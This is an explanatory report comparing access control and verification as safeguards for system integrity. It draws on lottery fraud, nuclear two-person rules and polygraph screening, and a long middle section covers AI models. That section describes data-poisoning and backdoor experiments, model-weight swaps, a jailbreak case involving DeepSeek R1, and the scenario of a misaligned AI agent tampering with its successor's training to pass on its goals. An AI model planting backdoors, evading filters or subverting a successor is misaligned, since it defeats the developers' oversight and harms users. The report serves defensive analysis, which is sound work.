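# Access control and verification as safeguards for the integrity of sensitive technology

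## Two ways to protect a system from secret changes

Some systems can do serious damage if somebody secretly alters them. Examples include a weapon's software, a chip in a military radio, the machine that draws a state lottery's numbers and an AI model that a government relies on. Owners have two broad ways to protect such a system. They can restrict who can reach it, which is access control, or check the system and how its makers built it, which is verification. Most owners do some of both. Each costs money and slows people down, so an organisation that has paid for one will want to know whether it can do less of the other.

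A lottery draw is a useful example because everyone agrees that the machine should give every number an equal chance and that nobody should know the result beforehand.

### What integrity means

A system has integrity if it is what its owners intended, with no secret or unauthorised changes. Security engineers list integrity beside confidentiality (keeping secrets) and availability (keeping the system running). A thief who copies the source code of a lottery program breaches its confidentiality, and a power cut on draw night takes away its availability. If someone rewrites the program so that sevens come up too often, it loses its integrity, even though the draw still goes out on time and no secret has leaked.

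The same division applies to AI. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) as an example of a threat to confidentiality, and a denial-of-service attack on a data centre as an example of a threat to availability. Their example for integrity is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. They think integrity gets too little attention from government and industry, whereas a company immediately loses revenue and customers in an outage.

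Protecting secrets and protecting integrity can call for opposite rules. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs need to read it, so it can't be secret, but military logistics in an emergency would depend on nobody having corrupted it. A single secrecy label cannot specify that everyone may read the database but almost no one may change it. Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* add that a person has to read a secret before leaking it, but can put bad data into a system without reading anything. Restricting what people read, the main tool for keeping secrets, therefore does little to protect integrity, and the owners have to place some trust in whoever writes to the system.

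Definitions of integrity differ on whether a system must work correctly to begin with. The *integrity* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary collects more than twenty definitions, several of which require only that nobody has altered the data without authority since its creation. By that test, a lottery machine with a fault in its original program has perfect integrity as long as no one touches it. NIST's *system integrity* entry is stricter, requiring the system to perform its intended function unimpaired, free from unauthorised manipulation, whether deliberate or accidental. Meeting that definition means establishing both that the system was right to begin with and that nobody has secretly changed it since. Access control can preserve a correct system, but it can't fix one that was faulty from the start.

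### Four ways a system can fail its owners

Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to a system, its data, its tools or its parts. An outsider who wants to tamper with a lottery machine must first get access to it, for example by burgling the studio or breaking into the supplier's network. An insider is anyone who already has legitimate access, including executives, contractors and AI agents acting under granted permissions. Eddie Tipton, who rigged the number generators of several US lotteries, was information security director at the association that supplied them.

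Honest mistakes can also compromise a system. On 28 July 2007 the Tennessee lottery switched its Cash 3 and Cash 4 games from numbered balls to a computer. Someone had typed a "u", for unique, where the program needed an "r", for repeating, so the machine could not draw numbers with repeated digits, such as 9-6-9. The fault lasted until 20 August. Players bought about $2 million worth of tickets that could not win, and the lottery later sued both the supplier, Smartplay International, and the test laboratory, Gaming Laboratories International (Claims Journal, 2008). The state comptroller's audit found no fraud.

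Bias is a systematic tendency for a system to favour some results over others. One ball might be slightly heavier than the rest, or a generator might favour low numbers. Bias is an effect, while tampering and error are causes, so the categories overlap: a tamperer can introduce a bias on purpose, and the Tennessee typing mistake introduced an extreme one by accident. Bias still needs separate treatment because overseers can inspect each result and see nothing wrong. A draw of 4-1-7 looks normal, for example, and the bias shows up only over a run of draws.

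In Tennessee, the problem should have shown up quickly. A fair machine produces a three-digit number with no repeated digit 72% of the time, and a four-digit number with none about 50% of the time. Ten draws of each game without a single repeat would happen by chance about once in 25,000 tries. Players had been e-mailing complaints since 1 August, and twelve days after the switch, the lottery's finance chief looked at data on 70 draws without a repeat. The executives still believed it was a fluke.

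### Access control

Access control is the set of rules and barriers that determine who can read, change or run a system. Physical controls at the Texas lottery's drawing studio include entryway seals that void when broken and an alarm that rings whenever an external door opens, according to the Texas Lottery Commission's *An Internal Audit of Drawing Studio Operations* (2025). For digital control, Britain's Gambling Commission advises the companies it licenses to keep source code in a secure environment and log every access to it.

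Restricting who can run a system can matter as much for its integrity as restricting who can change it. For example, someone who could run official lottery draws at will could keep drawing until a friend's numbers came up.

Barriers have to let some people through. The owners vet these trusted personnel and then presume they will not tamper. A two-person rule reduces reliance on that presumption by requiring a second qualified person to be present or give approval before anyone acts on a critical item. The Texas lottery uses a version of this rule. During each set of drawings, a lottery employee and an independent auditor fill in the same checklist on separate computers, and the software blocks the next step whenever their entries disagree. One dishonest employee can't get past that check alone, though two people working together might.

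### Verification of the process and of the product

Verification aims for what NIST's *System Assurance* entry describes as justified confidence that a system functions as intended and has no exploitable vulnerabilities, whether deliberate or accidental. Grounds for that confidence can come from two places.

Product verification means examining or testing the finished system, regardless of what is known about how it was made. Lotteries do a lot of this. The Texas Lottery's *RoundUp* (2007) describes how staff run unofficial "pre-test" draws before the real one, an independent statistician analyses the results for randomness, and an outside weights and measures laboratory certifies each ball. For computerised games, the Gambling Commission's *testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* requires an approved outside laboratory to statistically analyse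 a random number generator's output before release.

Process verification means checking evidence of how people designed, built or trained the system. For a number generator, that evidence includes design documents, the log of who opened the source code, and old versions with the dates the company retired them. The Gambling Commission also has laboratories read the source code, which falls somewhere between the two kinds of verification. Reading the code reveals something about the finished machine only if the machine runs that code, and showing that it does requires records of how the developers turned the code into the installed program.

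Experts have argued for decades over which kind deserves more weight. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford write that software certification mostly looks at the development process. They want it to be more like the safety certification of a baby walker, which consists of precisely defined tests on the product with measurable outcomes. Specialists at a workshop summarized in the National Research Council's *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) leaned the same way. They largely agreed that mature engineering processes make poor software less likely, but a typical opinion was that "process properties are not predictive of product properties".

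That is a strong case against relying on paperwork alone, but it is weaker when somebody is trying to cheat, because a lottery program, unlike a baby walker, can behave differently on the day of the test. If the program draws fairly on every date but one, it will pass any amount of statistical testing on the other dates. The best chance of catching it may be to examine the source code or the record of who changed it and when.

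### Why neither safeguard implies the other

Access control lowers the chance that someone makes a harmful change, and verification helps people find one if it is made. An owner can have extensive access control and almost no verification, or the reverse.

The Tennessee case shows that access control is no substitute for verification. No intruder was involved, and tighter security at the studio would not have corrected the typing mistake. The lottery needed a check of the program that ran the live draws. The laboratory had tested a test-draw function but not that program, and it maintained that its contract did not require it to do so. When complaints mounted, the lottery ran some trial draws on a separate test system, saw repeated digits and carried on. On 20 August the supplier finally ran a test that exposed the fault, and its executive vice president said the whole job took less than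 ten minutes.

Verification does not stop anyone from changing a machine after it has been tested. A technician can swap a component the day after a laboratory passes the machine. The test result remains valid only while something else prevents such changes, which is why the Texas auditor's duties include securing the drawing equipment as well as inspecting it.

Each safeguard also needs some of the other to work. MITRE's report describes the ideal form of computer access control, a "reference monitor" through which every request to read or change anything must pass. The monitor must be impossible to bypass, protected from modification, and provably correct. Proving it correct requires verification, without which the system's owners would not know whether the monitor works.

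### Two formal models

Biba's report also contains the best-known formal model of integrity, which restricts who may write to what. Every person or program gets an integrity level, and so does every file. A file's level depends on how much damage its sabotage could do. The "strict integrity" version then has three rules:

- A program may change only files at its own level or below.
- A program may read only files at its own level or above.
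- A program may call on other programs only at its own level or below.

Suppose the draw program has a high level and the lottery's public website a low one. The first rule stops the website's software from altering the draw program. The second stops the draw program from taking input from the website, because bad input can corrupt a good program just as a direct attack can. Biba compares a direct attack to a stabbing and an indirect one, through bad input, to poisoning someone's food.

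Under the two rules, a program that reads one file and writes another can have an integrity level no higher than that of the file it reads, and the file it writes can have a level no higher than the program's. The last file in any chain of such steps therefore has a level no higher than the first, so contaminated data can spread only to files at the same level or lower.

The reading rule keeps programs from seeing a great deal of useful information. Biba offers two looser versions. In one, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the lowest file it has read. He concedes that this has "rather disagreeable behavior", since a program can lock itself out of files it needs to change. The other version removes the reading rule and leaves each program to check its own input.

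Biba's model depends on two assumptions that matter more than its rules. It assumes that an outside authority has already established that the system works properly, and it leaves threats from within a component to program verification. Biba expects such components to be incorrect more often than malicious. The model also uses a person's security clearance to set the range of integrity levels at which others trust that person's programs. Biba justifies this in a one-sentence footnote, on the grounds that someone trusted not to divulge information is unlikely to modify it maliciously. Biba gives no data for this, and the case for requiring less assurance from cleared developers relies on much the same idea.

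Ten years later David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney proposed a model based more on bookkeeping than on military secrecy. Computer security specialists held a meeting in response in October 1987, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* covers. In the Clark–Wilson model, people can change important data only by running certified procedures, and the system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data. Duties are separated, so whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Other procedures check that the data is in a valid state.

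Those checks can also compare records with things outside the computer. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that, in the Clark–Wilson view, a company's records are a model of something real, so staff can check the books by counting the stock in the warehouse and the money in the bank. A lottery can check its ticket sales and prize payments in the same way. The draw itself is harder to check, because a random number has no correct value to compare it with, only a long-run pattern. Lotteries make up for this with witnesses and unpredictability. The Florida Lottery's *Draw Procedures*, for instance, provide for a public, filmed drawing in front of an outside accountant, with the machines and ball sets picked at random so that someone who tampers with one set of balls cannot count on that set being used.

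### The choice between them

In a simple model, access control and verification each add less when the other is already strong. Let *p* be the chance that a harmful change or flaw gets into the system, *d* the chance that verification finds it before it does harm, and *L* the loss if verification misses it. The expected loss is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Access control lowers *p* and verification raises *d*. If *p* is 10% and *d* is 50%, the chance of harm is 5%. Halving *p* reduces that to 2.5%, and so does raising *d* to 75%. But if *d* is already 99%, halving *p* only reduces the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.05%, which may not be worth the cost of the extra guards.

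In real systems, *p* and *d* differ for each of the four failures. A locked studio helps a lot against burglars, less against the staff who hold the keys, and hardly at all against a typing mistake or a heavy ball. A statistical test that would detect the heavy ball in a week might never detect a program that alters results on one date a year. The two quantities are also linked. People who expect an inspection to catch them are less likely to tamper, so verification can lower *p* as well. Tight access control can shut out the inspectors who would have raised *d*, and an insider with enough access can falsify the test records. Anyone choosing between the safeguards therefore has to ask, for a particular system and adversary, which one removes more of the risk and whether having one lessens the need for the other.

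## Listing the ways a system can be altered

To compare access control with verification, the system's owner first lists the ways somebody could alter the system. One method is to go through its design, data, tools, manufacture or training, delivery and operation in order. For each, the owner asks who can make a change and whether the change would leave a trace that an inspector could find later.

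A lottery machine's designer can write a flaw into the specification. A programmer can add one to the code, and so can whoever controls the compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. A factory worker can fit a different part, a courier can swap the whole machine, and a studio employee can change a setting just before the draw. These changes leave very different traces. A programmer's edit will show up in the code's version history if the company kept one, while the only sign of a swapped machine might be a broken seal.

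The list for an AI model is different because the model learns most of its behaviour from data rather than having it written by developers. Much of that data comes from people the developers do not know.

### The stages of an AI model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, most of it copied from the public web. In post-training, developers use smaller and more carefully chosen datasets to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. They then store the weights, copy them to their servers and run the model for customers.

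Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on this process into sabotage, which makes the model less capable or less efficient, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion could give the model a political bias, a backdoor or a secret loyalty, meaning a disposition to advance someone's interests without disclosing it. They consider poisoned training data the main route for both kinds of attack.

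Poisoning pre-training data requires no access to the company, because anyone can publish a web page. The attacker can't control whether a page gets past the company's filters, ends up in the training set or has the intended effect. Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, who may also be able to read the filtering code and write data that passes it. Banerjee and Aarne think companies worry more about outsiders, and so probably vet this data less thoroughly than web text. Outsiders can sometimes poison post-training data too, because some companies train on users' ratings, which a coordinated group could manipulate, and some buy data from outside suppliers.

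Poisoned data leaves no obvious mark on the finished weights. If the developer keeps an unaltered copy of the dataset, the poisoned text is still in it, but it can be hard to recognise. In one experiment described by Banerjee and Aarne, an AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

Crude edits to the weights are easier to spot. Setting weights to zero leaves the zeros behind, and adding random noise raises the model's error sharply above that of the snapshots developers routinely save. These changes are caught only if someone checks for them, and in a blog post that preceded the report, Banerjee suspects that developers may be moving too fast to do so.

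An attacker can also bypass the training process by preparing a poisoned model elsewhere and substituting it for the real one. This model swap requires access to the company's storage or deployment systems, and checks on the training data can't detect it. The swap does leave a clear trace, because the new file has a different hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the running model's hash with a reference hash. This doesn't work during training, when the weights change constantly.

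*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, suggests that leading AI companies probably do not reliably prevent swaps. If so, a swap could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look fairly safe, since even 0.1% of their data is a huge amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the absolute number of poisoned documents matters instead.

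They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio. Each model's training data had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and repeated every set-up three times, for 72 models in all.

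The simple backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. 250 poisoned documents were enough to create it at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in smaller tests of other backdoors, including one that made a model switch from English to German.

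The experiment is too limited to establish Banerjee and Aarne's suggestion that a small number of samples could poison language models of any size. Thirteen billion parameters is small for a frontier model, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

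No published pre-training experiment since then appears to have used a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Later work has mostly tested more harmful behaviour in smaller models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned pre-training data, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue the attacker's chosen command whenever it saw a certain kind of ordinary-looking file path.

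With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. On a single attempt, the rate was about half. The smallest agent issued it on only 13.1% of the prompts over 32 attempts. The backdoor therefore survived post-training and was stronger in larger agents.

However, 0.1% of the data was roughly half a million documents. The attack failed in all five runs that used 250 documents. The comparison with Souly and colleagues' 250 is not quite fair, because these documents averaged about 200 tokens and theirs averaged 1,680. A run with 2,500 documents is a closer match, with slightly more poisoned text than theirs. The largest agent in that run issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, although this was a single run with a different trigger that generally worked less well. Training a model to take a harmful action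 therefore seems to require much more poison than training it to produce gibberish, either because the action is harder to learn or because post-training removes some of the poison's effect.

*SilentCall* (2026) also finds that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but it reports a higher threshold. In 161 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

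The evidence on whether clean post-training removes poison is mixed. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the two largest kept less than 15%, the opposite of the trend that Hu and colleagues found. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a clean later stage switched off a backdoor from an earlier one, but the same type of training barely affected Hu and colleagues' backdoors. The studies tested different behaviours and used different training recipes, so their results don't contradict each other, but they give an owner little reason to rely on post-training to remove poison.

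The figure of 250 is good evidence that adding more clean data does not protect a model, but much weaker evidence of how hard it would be to put a dangerous backdoor in a frontier model.

### Whether outsiders can get documents in

Poisoned documents have no effect unless they reach the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of this for text added to web page comments. They found comments on 3.4% of a large sample of pages. When they simulated adding text to those comments, 71.9% of it survived extraction from the page, and 5.5% of that passed the filters of an openly documented training pipeline. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13%.

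At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Most of those pages would have no comments, so an attacker who skipped them would need far fewer attempts. But the researchers did not post on real websites, whose defences might have stopped them, and AI companies' own filters may differ. Other routes can be cheap too. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset of captioned images.

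There is little evidence that deliberate attacks work outside the laboratory. Russia's Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 websites, has published millions of articles optimised for AI companies' web crawlers, but Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles had entered training data and changed a model's behaviour. In one preliminary study that Banerjee cites, 5% of chatbot responses repeated disinformation. The chatbots rarely referred to Pravda sites, and did so almost only in answers on narrow topics with little reliable coverage. They may have found those sites through web search rather than training data.

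### The DeepSeek R1 case

Banerjee and Aarne give one example of a successful attack. They write that in 2025 a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator backdoored R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by placing malicious text in public code repositories. Their source is a blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), by Marco Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator.

Pliny publishes jailbreaks, prompts that get AI models to ignore their safety rules, and had a public repository of them for more than 25 models. According to the post, R1 would drop its restrictions when a user asked it to look into Pliny's work and act on it, even without an internet connection. The post concludes that R1 must have learned this from Pliny's repository.

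That is plausible, but the only evidence is the model's replies. Figueroa and Pliny do not report having access to the training data or running a control test, such as the same request with a different name. The request might have worked as an ordinary jailbreak, or R1 might have learned of Pliny's reputation from social media. Outsiders can hardly settle this, since Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires its data.

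It is also doubtful that this was an attack. Banerjee's earlier post uses a different example, xAI's Grok 4. By that account, the model had trained on so many posts containing Pliny's jailbreaks that a short tag with Pliny's name was enough to remove its safeguards. Banerjee calls this inadvertent and knows of no evidence that Pliny has secretly poisoned public repositories, which is hard to reconcile with the later report's description of R1. The R1 case is better treated as a possible accident than as a proven attack. An accident would still matter, because public text would have weakened a commercial model's safeguards without anyone breaking in.

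### Who already has access

Like anyone else, a foreign state can poison data on the public web, but it can also hack a company or recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, though the risk of retaliation and diplomatic damage discourages them from attacking. They expect terrorist groups to be mostly limited to poisoning public data.

Employees who work on training can already access the data, the code and often the weights. Executives may never touch these systems, but they can override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. They can also shape what the model is meant to do, and a change at that stage may look fully authorised. However, colleagues are more likely to notice an executive's intervention than a junior engineer's.

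AI agents already help write code at the companies that train them, and some may have permission to work on their own successors. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from its developers' intentions, could tamper with a successor's training to pass on its goals. In 2026, they thought models probably weren't capable enough to do this yet, but could be in the near future.

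An agent that generates training data might be able to alter a model without permission to edit anything. Banerjee describes an experiment in which a model with a preference for owls produced sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This works only when both models derive from the same base model, as a company's own systems often do.

Attackers can also combine paths. In a fictional scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, Chinese spies steal the credentials of pre-training engineers, learn how the company's data filters work, and then publish poisoned code that gets past them. Better access control would have made that attack harder, even though the poisoned code came through the public web.

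### Which paths access control can close

No company can vet everyone who writes on the internet, so access control cannot prevent people from altering a system through public data. A company can use less text from strangers, for instance by stripping out comments or giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, as Graf and colleagues suggest, but it may lose useful text. It can also keep its filters secret.

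After that it has to rely on checks, which would need to be extremely good. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. If the 250-document result held at that scale, an attacker could still succeed by supplying a thousand times as much poisoned text, which would be only 0.00029% of the data.

Very few people need to be able to swap the model weights that customers use, so a company can restrict that ability to a handful of staff and apply a two-person rule, though an executive might be able to override it. The company can only partly control post-training data, because it controls the storage but may not control its suppliers or the users whose ratings it collects.

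| Path | Who can use it without breaking in | Trace | What access control does | What verification does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design decisions | Executives, senior researchers | Design records, if anyone kept them | Little, because these people have authority over the rules | Independent reviewers can question the design |
| Public pre-training data | Anyone who publishes online | Text in the dataset, often hard to recognise | Protects the filters and stored copies, but cannot stop outsiders writing | Filters, source records and model tests are the main defence |
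| Post-training data | Staff, data suppliers, sometimes users | Text or ratings in the dataset, which may look harmless | Closes most of the internal path, but not suppliers or user ratings | Data audits and model tests cover what remains |
| Training code and data filters | Engineers, AI agents with permission to edit | Edit history, if nobody can alter it | Closes most of the path when a second person approves changes | Code review, and known bad samples that a working filter should catch |
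| Stored weights | Staff with access to storage | Crude edits show against saved snapshots | Closes most of the path | Comparison with snapshots catches crude edits |
| Model swap at delivery | Staff who deploy models | A different hash | Closes most of the path when a second person approves changes | Regular hash checks catch a swap if the reference is genuine |
| Triggers in operation | Anyone whose text the model reads | Logs of inputs and actions | Limits what the model can do, but cannot keep triggers out of outside text | Monitoring can catch harmful actions |

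## Restricting access to trusted people

Access control is most useful for protecting stored weights, training code and the delivery of a finished model, because few people need to handle them. The owner has to decide who those people are, what each of them may do, and who would notice if one of them misused their access.

### Setting up a restricted group

The owner first reduces the number of people who have access. At a large AI company, hundreds of employees might be able to overwrite the weights of the model that customers use. Many of them needed that permission for a past project and nobody took it back. Perhaps five still need it. Revoking the others' permission leaves an attacker fewer people to bribe and fewer passwords to steal.

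Trusted people get only the permissions their jobs require, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, part of a guide to securing AI systems, applies this principle to training by letting only people in certain roles start or change a training run. An engineer who watches a run for crashes can then read its results but not edit its data.

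Separation of duties divides a job so that no single person controls all of it. For example, one engineer writes a change to the training code, another approves it and a third installs it. The owner can add a two-person rule for any single step that could do serious damage.

Members of the trusted group should not be able to edit the logs of their own actions, since an administrator with that ability could delete the evidence. RAND recommends keeping backups, especially of logs, in storage that nobody can alter. It also suggests keeping camera footage and entry records from computing facilities for 90 days, which is long enough to investigate a burglary but not tampering discovered years later.

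The owner vets people before giving them access and keeps vetting them afterwards. RAND's guide ties access to security clearances and extends vetting to the vendors who supply data. Similarly, the US Defense Department has accredited whole companies to supply its chips.

### The two-person concept for nuclear weapons

The US military has one of the most developed versions of the two-person rule. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out a "two-person concept" meant to stop anyone acting alone from doing something incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon or its critical components. Each unit identifies "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task.

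Both people must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, the military's scheme for vetting people who work with nuclear weapons. They must also have completed safety training, know the safety requirements of the task and have orders to perform it. Each must be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". A cook with a spotless record therefore could not serve as the partner of a technician replacing a missile component, because the cook couldn't tell the right part from the wrong one. A team member who sees something wrong must step in immediately and report it.

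Several of the rules are meant to ensure that the second person is a real check on the first. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team. The guard who controls entry to a zone can't count as the partner of someone inside it. Two qualified people must escort any visitor who doesn't qualify.

The Air Force counts it as a violation if one person alone in a no-lone zone could have tampered with a weapon, and the unit must report it even if nothing happened. In a larger team, one member can go into a lavatory inside the zone, provided the weapon can't be reached from there. The rules allow exceptions in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon, or when the safety rules for that weapon specifically permit them.

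The two-person concept offers little protection against two people who conspire. It works best when there is a known right way to do the job. A technician's partner can compare each step with a written procedure, but someone watching a programmer write new code has no such procedure to check it against.

### Whether a seal can replace the second person

The Air Force mostly doesn't let people work alone near a component just because it is sealed, even though a seal is much cheaper than a second technician. It permits wire seals, which go on switches, covers and handles, only inside no-lone zones, where two people have to be present anyway. Only two-person teams may install seals and check that they remain intact. The people who store the seals and the stamping dies can't install them, since otherwise a technician could break a seal and fit a fresh one.

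Seals can partly replace a constant human presence when critical components are in storage or transit, though the instruction requires periodic inspections of the seals. It also allows devices, both inside and outside no-lone zones, that show whether someone has activated a component or reached its interior.

But a seal can't stop anyone. When a unit finds a broken seal, it must investigate, keep control of the weapon system, check the system's integrity and reseal it only if it passes. An owner who relies on seals must therefore be able to verify whatever is behind them or be willing to throw it away.

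### What screening can find

Vetting is supposed to keep dishonest people out of the trusted group. The best-studied vetting method is the polygraph, or lie detector, which records breathing, heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council reviewed the science behind it in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), at the request of the US Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons.

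The review includes an example with 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means roughly that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The committee thought real screening would be less accurate.

Examiners have to decide how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. The review gives results for a sensitive threshold, which catches most of the spies, and a lenient one, which passes most of the loyal employees. The last two rows of this table follow from the review's figures.

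| | Sensitive threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | about 1 in 4,200 | about 1 in 1,250 |

At the sensitive threshold, the agency has 1,606 suspects and cannot tell from the test which 8 are spies. At the lenient threshold, it has only 41 people to investigate, but 8 of the 10 spies keep their jobs. The lenient test classifies 99.5% of people correctly, which is less than the 99.9% the agency would get right by declaring everybody loyal without a test.

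Because spies are rare, most employees who fail the sensitive test are loyal. Before the test, the odds that an employee is a spy are 1 to 999. The test is failed by 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees, so failing it multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 999, or about 1 in 200. In a criminal investigation where half the suspects are guilty, the odds start at 1 to 1, and the same result raises them to 5 to 1, an 83% chance of guilt. For spies to make up half of the employees who fail, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 16% to 0.08% while the test still caught 80% of spies.

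A less accurate test flags more loyal employees for each spy it catches. The National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the review, calculates that a test with an accuracy index of 0.70 would flag 634 loyal employees for each spy if it were sensitive enough to catch 80% of spies. A trained spy may also know how to beat the polygraph. The National Research Council points out that the same limits apply to any screening method of similar accuracy, which would include a questionnaire or a program that scores employees by risk.

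The case for the polygraph as a deterrent is stronger. The committee thought the test probably discourages some violations and draws out some confessions, because people believe that it works. But it also warned that overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. In the last row of the table, passing the lenient test lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250, which is little reason to check that person's work less.

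In October 2006, the Department of Energy stopped using the polygraph to screen applicants and employees without a specific cause, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007), a report for the Congressional Research Service. This reduced the number of employees subject to testing from an earlier estimate of more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

Vetting is still useful. Of the 139 Americans officially charged with spying between 1940 and 1994, many were low-level staff who needed money, according to a study that the National Research Council cites, so it makes sense to check people's finances. The Council also notes that mistakes do less harm before hiring than after. A wrongly rejected applicant can usually find another job, and the agency can usually find another applicant. Wrongly suspending an experienced weapons designer does much more harm. This favours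 vetting applicants strictly and, for current staff, treating a bad result as a reason to investigate rather than to dismiss.

Spies are rare, which makes them hard to find by screening but also makes the two-person rule effective. If 10 of 10,000 employees are spies and the agency pairs people at random, the chance that both members of a pair are spies is about 1 in 1.1 million. The real risk is higher, because a spy can recruit a colleague or arrange to work with a friend, and an honest partner may not notice what the spy is doing. Even so, when most employees are honest, pairing them gives much more protection than trying to find the few who aren't.

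### Vetting after admission

Someone who was honest when hired may later run up debts or fall out with an employer. The US government used to reinvestigate people with security clearances every five or ten years. It has been replacing this with continuous vetting, in which computers check criminal, financial and other records for as long as a person holds a clearance. The Defense Department announced in October 2021 that it had enrolled all its clearance holders.

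Continuous vetting shortens the wait before an agency learns of an arrest or a bankruptcy. It is much less clear whether it catches people who intend sabotage, and no public study seems to measure this. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member with a top-secret clearance, posted classified documents online until his arrest in April 2023. The Air Force inspector general later found that colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job, which no check of court or bank records would have revealed. The inspector general also found that some colleagues had deliberately not reported all they knew.

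Owners can also monitor what people do with their access. In FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access in the age of AI*, Gary Barlet argues that a valid login doesn't show that what the user does next is safe, and that agencies should investigate accounts that connect to unfamiliar systems or depart from their normal work. Barlet works for Illumio, a company that sells network security, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the point is sound because someone using a stolen password looks like its owner at login.

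Rare offenders are a problem for monitoring too. A system that wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 employees each day would produce 100 false alarms, but investigators can follow these up. The National Research Council observed that doctors can use imperfect screening tests when a more accurate second test exists, and that the polygraph has none. Monitoring has a rough equivalent, because investigators can read the log of an odd login and ask the employee's manager whether there was a good reason for it.

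### Eddie Tipton's lottery software

Tipton held several of the roles that separation of duties is supposed to keep apart. Boshart (2017) reports that he directed information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association and also wrote the software that picked the numbers. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), he helped update Wisconsin's software in late 2007, had remote access to its machines at times, and was present for some of the regular security audits.

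The machines were supposed to begin each draw with a Geiger counter reading of background radiation. That reading supplied a random "seed", the number from which an algorithm calculated the winning numbers. Tipton's code replaced the random seed with one based on facts he knew, such as the name of the machine and the range of numbers in the game. It did this only if the draw fell on day 147, 327 or 363 of the year (27 May, 23 November or 29 December in most years), on a Wednesday or Saturday, and after 8 p.m.

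Forgrave reports in *The Big Read* that Tipton had narrowed the nearly 11 million possible results of the Hot Lotto draw of 29 December 2010 to a few hundred. Tipton would set a test computer to the date and time of a coming draw, run the program repeatedly, and write down the results for others to play. In Wisconsin's Megabucks game, only four of roughly 300 draws in three years met his conditions.

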